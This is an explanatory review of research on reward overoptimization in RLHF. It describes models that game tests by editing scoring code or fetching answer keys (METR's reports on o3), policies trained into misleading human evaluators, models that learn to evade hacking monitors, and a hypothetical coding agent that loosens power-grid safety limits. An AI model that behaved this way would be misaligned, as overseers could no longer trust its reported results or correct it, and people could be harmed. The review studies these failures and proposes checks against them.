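In the reading task, the policy chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and wrote an argument for its choice. Three to five readers with no time limit had already determined the right answer. In the programming task, the policy wrote a Python program. The program counted as correct if it passed all of a benchmark's tests for it, 34 on average.

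Wen and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter policies with PPO. For the reading task they used two reward models, one that imitated human judgements of such arguments and a general one built from Chatbot Arena data, which comes from a website where users compare responses from two models. For the programming task, the policy earned a reward if its program passed the two simplest tests. This imitated evaluators in a pilot study, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

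The programming reward was a good proxy by the usual standard. Its correlation with the evaluators' verdicts was 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between evaluators. True correctness correlated at only 0.49 with those verdicts, so the reward predicted the evaluators' approval better than correctness did.

The evaluators were 35 experienced readers and 10 students with Python experience. The readers had the passage and three minutes per answer, while the students had ten minutes and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgments and didn't know whether an answer came from the initial or the optimized policy.

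| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers that evaluators approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

True correctness barely rose in any of the three cases. In the first row, the evaluators ended up less accurate than chance, although their "unsure" judgments counted as rejections, which added to their errors on correct answers.

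The evaluators hadn't simply become more lenient. If half the answers in the first row were correct both before and after training, the changes in approval and error rate imply that evaluators accepted wrong answers about 22 points more often and correct ones about 10 points less often. These shifts partly cancel in the approval rate, which rose by only 6 points. The evaluators also kept trying. They used the full three minutes on the reading task for both policies, and they spent slightly longer on the optimized policy's programs than on the initial policy's.

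If these evaluators had been the gold standard, a proxy-gold plot would have shown both rewards rising. A developer would have concluded that the policy hadn't reached its peak and might have raised the KL budget. The KL divergence would not have revealed the problem, because it measures how far the policy has moved, not whether the evaluators can still judge its answers.

The same plot could also make a good policy look bad. As a control, Wen and colleagues trained policies on true correctness. These policies gave more correct answers, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. On the reading task, this was partly because the reward did nothing to improve the arguments. A developer who judged policies by approval would have chosen the ones that misled people over the ones that had become more accurate.

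*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar pattern with a different measure. After RLHF, more than 80% of responses received the top rating for satisfaction, an increase of 48% over the initial model. On the Marketplace benchmark, four kinds of misleading language also became more common: empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims, and paltering (using true statements to create a false impression). If satisfaction were the gold reward, this training run would also look like a success.

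### A dispute over the reading task

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, argue that errors in the training setup caused much of the effect. When they reran the reading task with the general reward model, they reproduced the original pattern, in which the proxy reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. But the trained policy chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time, regardless of the question.

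The code turned out to cut the passages to a small fraction of their length before giving them to the policy. GPT-4o judged that for 86–88% of the questions, the remaining text didn't contain enough information to determine the answer. The reward models received none of the passage. The policy therefore usually couldn't find the right answer, and the reward model couldn't have identified it, but the policy could still raise its reward by writing arguments that sounded better.

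Chandna and colleagues then gave the full passage to both models, switched to a newer Llama model that could read it, and asked the policy to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed at about 50% in the original setup.

Chandna and colleagues also ran a version with the new model and prompts but without the full passages. Accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the proxy reward rose, so they concluded that reward hacking had already disappeared. This is a stricter definition of reward hacking than Wen and colleagues used, which required only that approval rise by more than correctness. A policy that becomes more persuasive without becoming more accurate would still meet the original definition. Chandna and colleagues can't say whether this policy did, because they didn't repeat the human evaluation.

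Wen and colleagues replied that the reward models' flaws were part of the design, since real evaluators also work with limited information. But their paper doesn't mention the missing passages and presents the training as a standard pipeline. Most developers would want a reward model to see the text that an answer is about.

The critique is convincing about the size of the effect on the reading task, so the numbers in the table aren't reliable estimates of what well-run RLHF does to human judgement. But they show that a gold standard based on approval can fail, because human evaluators who had the passage approved more of the policy's answers even though it hadn't become more accurate.

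The programming result is less affected. Chandna and colleagues found that the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense programs that are hard to read. They didn't retrain the programming policy, so nobody knows how much of the effect would remain with longer limits. They also don't dispute that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people.

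### Sudden changes in behaviour

The curves in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) are smooth, but *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) reports cases in which the true reward fell abruptly.

Pan and colleagues wrote nine flawed proxy rewards for four simulations of road traffic, epidemic policy, insulin treatment and an Atari game. They then trained policies whose parameter counts varied by a factor of between 100 and 10,000. In five of the nine cases, optimizing the proxy led to a policy with low true reward. In four of those five, the behaviour changed sharply once the policy reached a certain size, which they call a phase transition.

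In one traffic simulation, a policy controls a car that has to merge onto a highway. The true reward includes the average commute time, but the proxy uses average speed. Smaller policies merged and slowed the other cars a little, while larger ones stopped the car on the ramp.

A made-up example shows why this raises the proxy, average speed. Suppose 19 cars are on the highway and one is waiting to join. If it merges and everyone slows to 20 metres per second, the average is 20. If it stays stopped on the ramp and the others drive at 22, the average is 20.9, even though the waiting car never arrives.

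At such a transition, the proxy reward rose quickly as the true reward dropped, so a sudden jump in proxy reward is worth investigating. However, the jump happens at the same time as the failure, so it gives no advance warning, and a legitimate improvement can also cause one. Pan and colleagues found little sign of the coming change in smaller policies. KL divergence from an initial policy isn't a natural measure here, since these policies learn from scratch instead of starting from a pretrained model.

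Some of their results resemble the 2022 curves. When they trained a policy on the Atari game for longer, the proxy and true rewards both rose at first, and then the true reward fell. With another proxy for the same game, larger policies scored higher on both rewards. A flawed proxy can therefore lead to a gradual decline in the true reward, a sudden decline, or no decline.

The phase transitions don't contradict the smooth curves, because Pan and colleagues mainly varied the size of the policy, while Gao and colleagues tested only two policy sizes and couldn't have seen a threshold beyond the larger one. A developer who measures the peak on a small policy and reuses the KL budget on a much larger one is assuming there is no such threshold.

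Averaging over many prompts can also hide an abrupt change. If a policy suddenly loses 2 points of gold reward on 1% of prompts, the average falls by only 0.02. If gold reward drops suddenly at a different KL divergence for each kind of prompt, the average curve may still look smooth.

Pan and colleagues propose comparing each new policy's behaviour with that of a trusted policy that performs moderately well, and investigating any large differences. They released a set of policies that others can use to test detectors of such differences. In the traffic example, a comparison could reveal that the car no longer merges, which neither reward's average would show directly.

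### Policies that manipulate the grader

Gao and colleagues warned that adversarial Goodhart, in which the policy actively manipulates the proxy, might break their scaling laws once models were capable of it. They also suggested that adversarial behaviour could come with phase changes like those Pan and colleagues found.

Newer models manipulate graders. METR, an organisation that tests how well AI systems carry out long tasks on their own, describes examples in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). Several models, mainly OpenAI's reasoning model o3, tried to get high scores on programming and AI research tasks without solving them. In some attempts they altered the tests or the scoring code, and in others they retrieved the answers that the scoring program compared theirs against.

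The rate of reward hacking depended heavily on the kind of task. On HCAST, a broad set of software tasks, METR found reward hacking in 0.7% of o3's runs. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, it was more than 43 times as common, which implies a rate of at least 30%. On one RE-Bench task, o3 reward hacked in every run. METR suggests that the difference may be because o3 could read the whole scoring function on RE-Bench tasks, though those tasks were also harder and used different supporting software. METR measured these rates on a pre-release version of o3 and saw similar results with the released version.

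METR also tested whether o3 had misunderstood the tasks. After o3 planned to hack the reward on one task, METR asked it ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. On some other tasks, it reliably answered that its actions matched the user's intentions. METR then added instructions to the prompt of one task and ran each version 20 times. Telling o3 to solve the task as intended or not to cheat made almost no difference. Even when the prompt presented the task as helping scientists with research with real-world consequences, o3 planned to hack the reward in 14 of 20 runs.

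This is closer to adversarial Goodhart than anything in the 2022 experiment, because the policy acts on the grader. The match is imperfect because o3 usually described its strategy openly, and the tests don't establish that it was pursuing any goal other than a high score. METR didn't plot reward against KL divergence, so its results can't show whether the 2022 formulas hold for such models. They do show that models now have the ability that Gao and colleagues thought theirs lacked.

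The average score would have signaled a problem on some tasks but not on others. METR's tasks with open-ended scores sometimes produced impossibly high results, which are easy to notice. But many HCAST tasks are scored pass or fail, and none can score above 1. If reward hacks in 0.7% of runs each raised the score from 0 to 1, the average would rise by 0.007.

KL divergence would be even less informative. Suppose the initial policy manipulates the grader once in a million runs and training raises this to 0.7%, leaving the relative odds of everything else unchanged. The divergence is

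$$0.007 \ln\frac{0.007}{10^{-6}} + 0.993 \ln\frac{0.993}{0.999999} \approx 0.055 \text{ nats}$$

A policy that manipulated the grader in every run would be 13.8 nats from the initial policy. The final policies in the 2020 summarization work were 14 and 18 nats from theirs, and people liked their summaries. The size of the divergence therefore doesn't distinguish reward hacking from useful training.

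Trying to remove reward hacking can make it harder to find. METR warns against penalizing a model whenever a monitor catches it hacking, because this favours hacks that the monitor misses. It cites a 2025 OpenAI study by Baker and colleagues, on reasoning models in coding tasks, as evidence that a model under strong optimization can learn to evade the monitor and keep hacking. In the terms of the 2022 experiment, the monitor becomes part of the proxy, so a fall in detected hacks may mean that the policy has overoptimized the proxy.

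Reward hacking on one set of tasks may also affect behaviour elsewhere. Wang and colleagues review evidence that models trained on apparently harmless shortcuts can later deceive people or strategically evade oversight. A November 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic examined reward hacking in production training. A gold curve that covers only prompts like those used in training can't reveal this spread. The KL divergence is also usually measured on training prompts, so it could stay within its limit while behaviour on other prompts changed.

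### Checks that could give a warning

The most direct test for the intent-data gap is to give some evaluators much more time than the labelers had. Developers can take random answers from the initial policy and a later version, have these evaluators identify the wrong ones, and then measure what share of the wrong answers ordinary evaluators approve. If that share grows during training, approval has become a less reliable guide to correctness.

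This comparison needs far fewer judgements than a full curve. With 100 wrong answers from each policy, the difference between two approval rates near 50% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, small enough to detect a 24-point increase like the one in the first row of the table. Detecting an increase of 5 points would take about 800 wrong answers from each policy.

A quick look by the developers isn't a substitute for careful evaluation because, as Wen and colleagues point out, the same answers can mislead developers too. Careful evaluation also works best when a question has a verifiable answer. For advice or long-term plans, an extra hour of checking may not reveal whether a response is good.

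Developers can find out how good their auditors are by testing them on a model with a known flaw. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released a model for this purpose in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. It exploits biases in reward models and conceals this. They based it on a model that four human teams had investigated earlier that year.

A second check is a held-out grader, which scores responses but never influences training. In one of Wen and colleagues' programming examples, the optimized policy's program passed all four of an evaluator's tests, and the evaluator was fully confident that it was correct, but it passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's own tests. It would pass four tests drawn at random from the benchmark only about once in 200 tries, because $0.268^4$ is about 0.005. The evaluator's tests were much easier to pass than random ones, and the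 training reward had also used the easiest tests. Drawing tests at random from a large hidden set would avoid this bias toward easy tests.

A held-out reward model is less useful if it learned from the same labels as the reward model used in training, since it may then overrate the same answers. Held-out graders, including hidden tests, also become less useful over time if developers repeatedly keep whichever policy scores best on them, because they become another target. METR suggests that when a monitor finds a loophole in the scoring function, developers fix the loophole instead of punishing the model for using it.

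If a model writes out its reasoning, the grader can read that too. In a pilot with OpenAI, METR wrote a classifier for reward hacking, and OpenAI ran it on 2,752 of METR's past requests to o3. METR then reviewed the 15 highest-scoring cases and 10 random ones, and confirmed that the classifier had correctly identified reasoning about reward hacking. This check would become less reliable if developers trained the model to avoid being flagged.

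The third check is to read the highest-scoring responses. An average can hide a few extreme scores, but sorting by score puts them at the top. METR used this method on RE-Bench. Whenever it found reward hacking among the top runs of a task family, it reviewed every run in that family and found many more cases, because most failed attempts at reward hacking had ordinary scores. The method doesn't work when many runs share the maximum score, so METR had another language model search the HCAST runs instead.

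METR compared the two methods on RE-Bench runs by an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New). It found three cases of reward hacking by reading the top runs and four by using the language model, with two cases in common. If the methods missed cases independently, the total would be about $3 \times 4 / 2 = 6$, one more than the five METR found. The numbers are too small for a precise estimate, and the total would be higher if both methods tend to miss the same subtle cases. METR says that its counts may be significant underestimates.

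Developers should therefore also read some responses at random, including ones with ordinary scores. If reward hacking occurs in 0.7% of runs, a random sample of 100 runs has about an even chance of including a case, and a 95% chance requires about 430 runs.

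## Judging whether the curves narrowed the problem

Goodhart's law concerns the gap between any measure and what people want. Gao and colleagues measured the gap between two reward models, averaged over prompts, as a function of KL divergence. A critic could argue that researchers worked on this narrower problem and neglected the rest because it came with coefficients and an experiment that was easy to run. As a sign of this, the critic could cite Aouad and colleagues, who describe a limit on divergence from the initial policy as a "consensus recipe" against overoptimization.

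The charge that the curves narrowed the problem contains three checkable claims: that later studies kept treating a model's score as the truth, that researchers tested their fixes on the same kind of experiment that had defined the problem, and that they studied averages instead of worst cases.

In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper and colleagues (2023) make related points about RLHF in general, though not about the curves. They describe two problems that they consider fundamental. The first is that reward models can generalize badly even from correctly labelled data, because many different reward functions fit the same comparisons. The second is that reward models learn what people approve of, which may not be what benefits them. The 2022 experiment covers only the first problem.

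*The Alignment Ceiling* (Lambert and Calandra, 2023) describes a concern it calls "objective mismatch". Developers assume that a rising reward means a better model, but nobody has shown that the reward tracks the evaluations that matter, and those evaluations are incomplete. One of the paper's examples is a Llama 2 chat model that refused to explain how to "kill" a Linux process, which means stopping a program. If a gold reward model had given such refusals high scores, they would have counted as an improvement in the 2022 experiment.

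### What stood for the truth

The table sorts the main studies by their standard of truth.

| Standard of truth | Studies | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| A gold reward model | Gao and colleagues (2022), Coste and colleagues (2023), Laidlaw and colleagues (2024), Razin and colleagues (2025), Wolf and colleagues (2025), Aouad and colleagues (2026) | Every difference between that model and people |
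| A general language model | *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Ramé and colleagues (2024) | The judge's own biases |
| A larger reward model and a general language model | Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) | Biases that both judges share |
| A gold reward model, GPT-4 and people | Zhang and colleagues (2024) | Faults that people miss |
| People | Stiennon and colleagues (2020) | Faults that people miss |
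| Known answers | Wen and colleagues (2024), Huang and colleagues (2025) | Everything except correctness |

Of the eleven studies here that came after the 2022 paper, five relied on a gold reward model alone, and four more used a model as a judge for at least part of their results. The gold standard was still a reward model in 2026, although it had grown from 6 billion parameters in 2022 to 70 billion.

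The reason seems to be cost. RLHF Book's *Lecture 9*, a course lecture that calls the 2022 paper "seminal", gives the same reason.

The claim about synthetic truth is therefore mostly right, but it doesn't undermine the basic finding that quality rises and then falls as optimization increases. Stiennon and colleagues saw this pattern when human labelers judged quality, and Huang and colleagues saw it when they measured quality by correct answers to maths problems. The formulas and their coefficients might still depend on a synthetic truth, because the studies that fitted them used a reward model or GPT-4 as the judge.

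### Fixes and the experiment that defined the problem

Ensembles appeared to work better in Coste and colleagues' tests with a gold model than in Eisenstein and colleagues' tests with human comparisons, where every member could learn the same bias from the labels. A simple calculation shows how much a synthetic test can overstate the benefit of a fix.

Suppose a reward model's score is the sum of three independent, normally distributed parts, each with a variance of 1: true quality, label error, and the model's own error. The gold reward is true quality plus label error. An optimizer selects responses that score three standard deviations above average. Now suppose a fix removes the model's own error completely.

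| | Before the fix | After the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in proxy reward | 5.2 | 4.2 |
| Gain in gold reward | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| Gain in true quality | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| Gap between proxy and gold reward | 1.7 | 0 |
| Gap between proxy reward and true quality | 3.5 | 2.1 |

In a synthetic experiment, the fix would appear to close the gap, when it had really closed only 39% of it. The experiment would still correctly show that the fix helps, since true quality rises by 22%. The greater danger is that developers respond to a good result by raising the KL budget, which could take the policy to responses where the label errors are much larger.

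The claim that synthetic experiments make fixes look good holds for particular fixes, but not for the whole literature. In the 2022 experiment, a KL penalty did no better than early stopping, which disappointed people who expected it to help. Some researchers also tested their fixes outside the synthetic setup. Zhang and colleagues, for example, asked people to compare responses.

### Proxies that can never fail

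A month before the scaling laws appeared, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, took the opposite approach to averaging. They asked whether any improvement in the proxy could ever make things worse. Let $J_1$ be a policy's average proxy reward and $J_2$ its average true reward. The two rewards are "hackable" if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

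$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and its owner values each clean room at 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen, while the owner prefers the two rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom equally never ranks two sets of clean rooms in the opposite order from the owner, even though it omits the kitchen, a third of the owner's goal.

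The proxy is safe only if the robot always cleans the same rooms. Suppose one policy always cleans only the attic, and another cleans the kitchen every day and the attic on a random nine days out of ten. The proxy scores them 1 and 0.9, while the owner scores them 1 and 1.9. Switching from the second policy to the first raises the proxy score but lowers the owner's, so the proxy is hackable.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this always happens in problems with finitely many states and actions. If all stochastic policies are available, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy. This follows from the geometry that Karwowski and colleagues also use, in which each reward is a direction in the space of policies. If two directions differ even slightly, some small change to the policy increases one reward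 and decreases the other. If the angle between them is 10 degrees, one in 18 randomly chosen small changes does this. The result also holds when only policies that nearly maximize the proxy are available. But if only finitely many policies are available, useful unhackable proxies always exist.

Language models choose their words at random, so every proxy in the 2022 experiment, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, was hackable. A smooth curve is compatible with this because the theorem proves that a harmful change exists, while the curve shows how much harm an actual optimizer did. Skalse and colleagues write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking" and call for experiments on how often hacking occurs and how bad it gets. Their illustration of hacking shows the true reward rising and then falling.

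They also admit that their definition is arguably too strict. It counts policies with a low proxy reward but a high true reward, and an optimizer is unlikely to find most of those. For example, a robot learning to wash dishes won't also learn to solve climate change.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) points out that Laidlaw and colleagues use a looser definition, under which a proxy that correlates with the true reward is hackable only if the policy that maximizes it is worse than the initial policy. The difference is large on the illustrative reinforcement learning curve, where the gold reward starts to fall at 20 nats but doesn't drop below its starting level until 148.

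The theorem limits what developers can conclude from a favourable curve. If a developer optimizes to 20 nats and sees no decline, this is evidence about that optimizer up to 20 nats, but it can't show that the proxy is safe to optimize without limit. Skalse and colleagues conclude that developers must restrict either the available policies or the amount of optimization, and a KL budget is one way to do that.

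### When extreme optimization leads to catastrophe

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, study the far end of the curve, where an agent that knows its environment perfectly finds the best possible policy for a fixed reward. They call the reward consequentialist because it depends only on outcomes, rather than scoring actions directly.

They compare two baselines. An untrained robot just falls over, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot with an arbitrary goal rearranges the world to suit that goal, probably with terrible results. They define a catastrophe as performance below a threshold between these two levels. Their main theorem gives the minimum amount of information about human preferences that a reward must contain to keep the agent above the threshold.

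A simple version shows where the number comes from. Suppose that one outcome in a million is acceptable, and that the possible outcomes fall into a billion equally likely groups. The environment makes only one group attainable, and the designer doesn't know in advance which one. The agent brings about the attainable outcome that its reward ranks highest. For this outcome to be acceptable half the time, the reward has to rank an acceptable outcome first in about half of the groups. The information needed for each group is at least

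$$0.5 \log_2 \frac{0.5}{10^{-6}} + 0.5 \log_2 \frac{0.5}{1 - 10^{-6}} \approx 9 \text{ bits}$$

so the total is about 9 billion bits. A single comparison label provides at most one bit. The designer would therefore need at least 9 billion comparisons, or 100,000 times as many as the 90,000 used to train each proxy in the main 2022 experiment.

The bits add up because the theorem assumes that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. This is false for the responses in the 2022 experiment. If it were true, the proxies would have done no better than chance on held-out comparisons, but those with enough training data did. Marklund and colleagues also prove a version in which similar outcomes form clusters that share a value, but the value of one cluster still reveals nothing about the value of another. They argue that the required information would remain enormous,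 and leave more realistic kinds of generalization to future work. Their claim that the results apply to any objective from current industrial training therefore seems too strong.

The paper's results agree with the 2022 curves about weak optimization. Marklund and colleagues prove that even a reward with very little information can be useful, a result they call Goldilocks' Law. For any limit on the information, some proxy and strength of KL penalty together beat the best uninformed policy on average, as long as the equally good uninformed policies sometimes turn out to differ in quality. Performance can thus rise under weak optimization and collapse under extreme optimization. Citing the 2022 paper, they list early stopping as one way to avoid the collapse, though it also limits how useful the system can be. Another is to keep updating the reward as the agent acts, which their theorem doesn't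 cover.

The disagreement is about how bad outcomes get past the peak. Aouad and colleagues use a similar model but reach a much milder conclusion, because they treat responses outside the data as average in quality, so a mistaken choice loses only the improvement. In the catastrophe model, an unfamiliar outcome that a capable agent works to bring about is far worse than doing nothing.

A chatbot's single response can do limited damage, though Stiennon and colleagues' garbled summaries show that it can be worse than average. An agent that runs a power grid could do far more. Curves measured on single responses can't show which model fits such an agent, and the fact that they decline smoothly is no evidence against a catastrophe. The charge that the curves narrowed the problem is therefore partly right about worst cases, because the standard experiment doesn't test them, although theorists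 kept studying them.

### What a narrow experiment made possible

Gao and colleagues openly left out the mismatch between labels and human intent. In the forum post that announced the paper, leogao, the first author, wrote that this mismatch "plausibly contains a majority of the difficulty of outer alignment". Outer alignment is the problem of choosing a training objective that matches what people want. Researchers usually distinguish it from inner alignment, the problem of getting the trained system to pursue that objective. By Gao's estimate, the curves may cover only the smaller part of outer alignment, and none of inner alignment.

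Leaving the rest out made sense. If human labelers had judged the policies in 2022, a fall in quality could have come from the reward model's errors, inconsistent labels, or labelers who had been fooled. With a gold model, it can come only from the proxy. Lambert and Calandra criticize RLHF, but they also recommend holding the evaluation fixed in this way while studying the reward, because otherwise the parts of the system "can quickly become contaminated with each other". They give research on ensembles and weight averaging as one example.

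The separation also strengthened the warning in one respect. Overoptimization happened in 2022 even though the labels contained no errors by the experiment's own standard. Careless labelers could have explained the bad summaries of 2020, in which case better labelers might have fixed the problem.

Narrow claims can also turn out to be wrong, which is nearly impossible for Strathern's version of Goodhart's law. The advance prediction from the best-of-n formula could have failed but held. The expectation that a larger policy would overoptimize sooner was wrong, at least for the two sizes tested. Gao and colleagues also mention that curves from the WebGPT setting looked similar, which is weak evidence that the shape isn't specific to one set of prompts.

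This defence justifies the original experiment better than it justifies the later research. In 2022, Gao and colleagues listed checking the synthetic setting against the real world as future work, and suggested that errors shared between reward models might keep the results from transferring. Judging by the table of truth standards, researchers seem to have extended the synthetic experiment more often than they checked it.

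### Buying safety with a larger reward model

With a larger reward model, the policy gained more gold reward before that reward began to fall. Read optimistically, this means developers could make RLHF safer by using more compute for the reward model, and safety could improve along with the rest of the technology. Few safety methods come with a measured trend of this kind.

This reading assumes that a reward model that predicts the labels better is also a better guide to what people want. With unlimited size and data, a reward model would perfectly predict which response the labelers prefer. In the example with three equal parts, unlimited compute would remove the model's own error, but this would reduce the gap between proxy reward and true quality only from 3.5 to 2.1. If labelers approve wrong answers, as Wen and colleagues' evaluators did, a reward model that perfectly predicts their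 labels will give those answers high reward.

The reading also holds only if safety margins grow faster than developers use them up. A larger reward model moves the peak to a higher KL, but a developer who raises the KL budget by the same amount is as close to the peak as before. Compute alone is also not enough, since even the largest proxies needed a minimum number of comparisons.

Compute might also improve the labels. In a proposal called recursive reward modelling, AI systems trained with earlier reward models help people evaluate harder tasks. Gao and colleagues describe RLHF as a first step towards this method, which they hope can reduce the mismatch between labels and intent, though they note that it has theoretical limits. The curves can't show whether the method works, because the gold model produces its labels without assistance.

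### Rewards that programs check

Developers now train many models with rewards from programs, such as unit tests for code or checkers for maths answers. This method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, often needs no learned reward model. In those cases the 2022 coefficients mostly don't apply, because a checker has no parameter count to increase and isn't trained on comparisons.

Even the shape of the curve can change. Suppose 30% of a model's programs are correct, 1% are wrong but pass the tests, and the rest fail. Best-of-n sampling with many samples will almost always find a program that passes, and 97% of passing programs are correct. Drawing more samples makes quality level off rather than fall, because all passing programs get the same score.

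On a harder problem, where 0.01% of the programs are correct and 0.1% are wrong but pass, only 9% of the selected programs are correct, so passing the same tests is much weaker evidence of correctness. Reinforcement learning can make this worse because it favours whatever passes most reliably. If honest attempts pass 30% of the time and rewriting the tests always works, training pushes the policy towards rewriting the tests. METR's results with o3 show that models can find such methods.

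Wang and colleagues' Proxy Compression Hypothesis holds that human feedback, feedback from AI judges and programmatic checks share a weakness because each reduces a complicated goal to a simple score. For example, a checker that looks only at the final answer gives a valid proof and a fabricated argument the same reward. The hypothesis organizes existing findings but, unlike the 2022 formulas, doesn't predict how much optimization is too much. Still, programmatic checks do seem to move the problem to the grader. The curves measured a learned reward model's errors on unfamiliar responses. Programmatic checks can remove those errors and still leave a gap between what the grader rewards and what the developer intended, which the curves didn't measure.

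Marklund and colleagues imagine a coding agent that maintains the software for a power grid. The agent is rewarded for fewer outages and for code that passes tests in a simulator. Most outages happen because safety systems shut equipment down when a sensor reading crosses a limit, so the agent loosens the limits and changes the simulator so that the code still passes. Both measures improve while the risk of a major blackout grows. A developer who noticed this could fix the reward, but Marklund and colleagues argue that there are far too many possible failures to find and exclude in advance.
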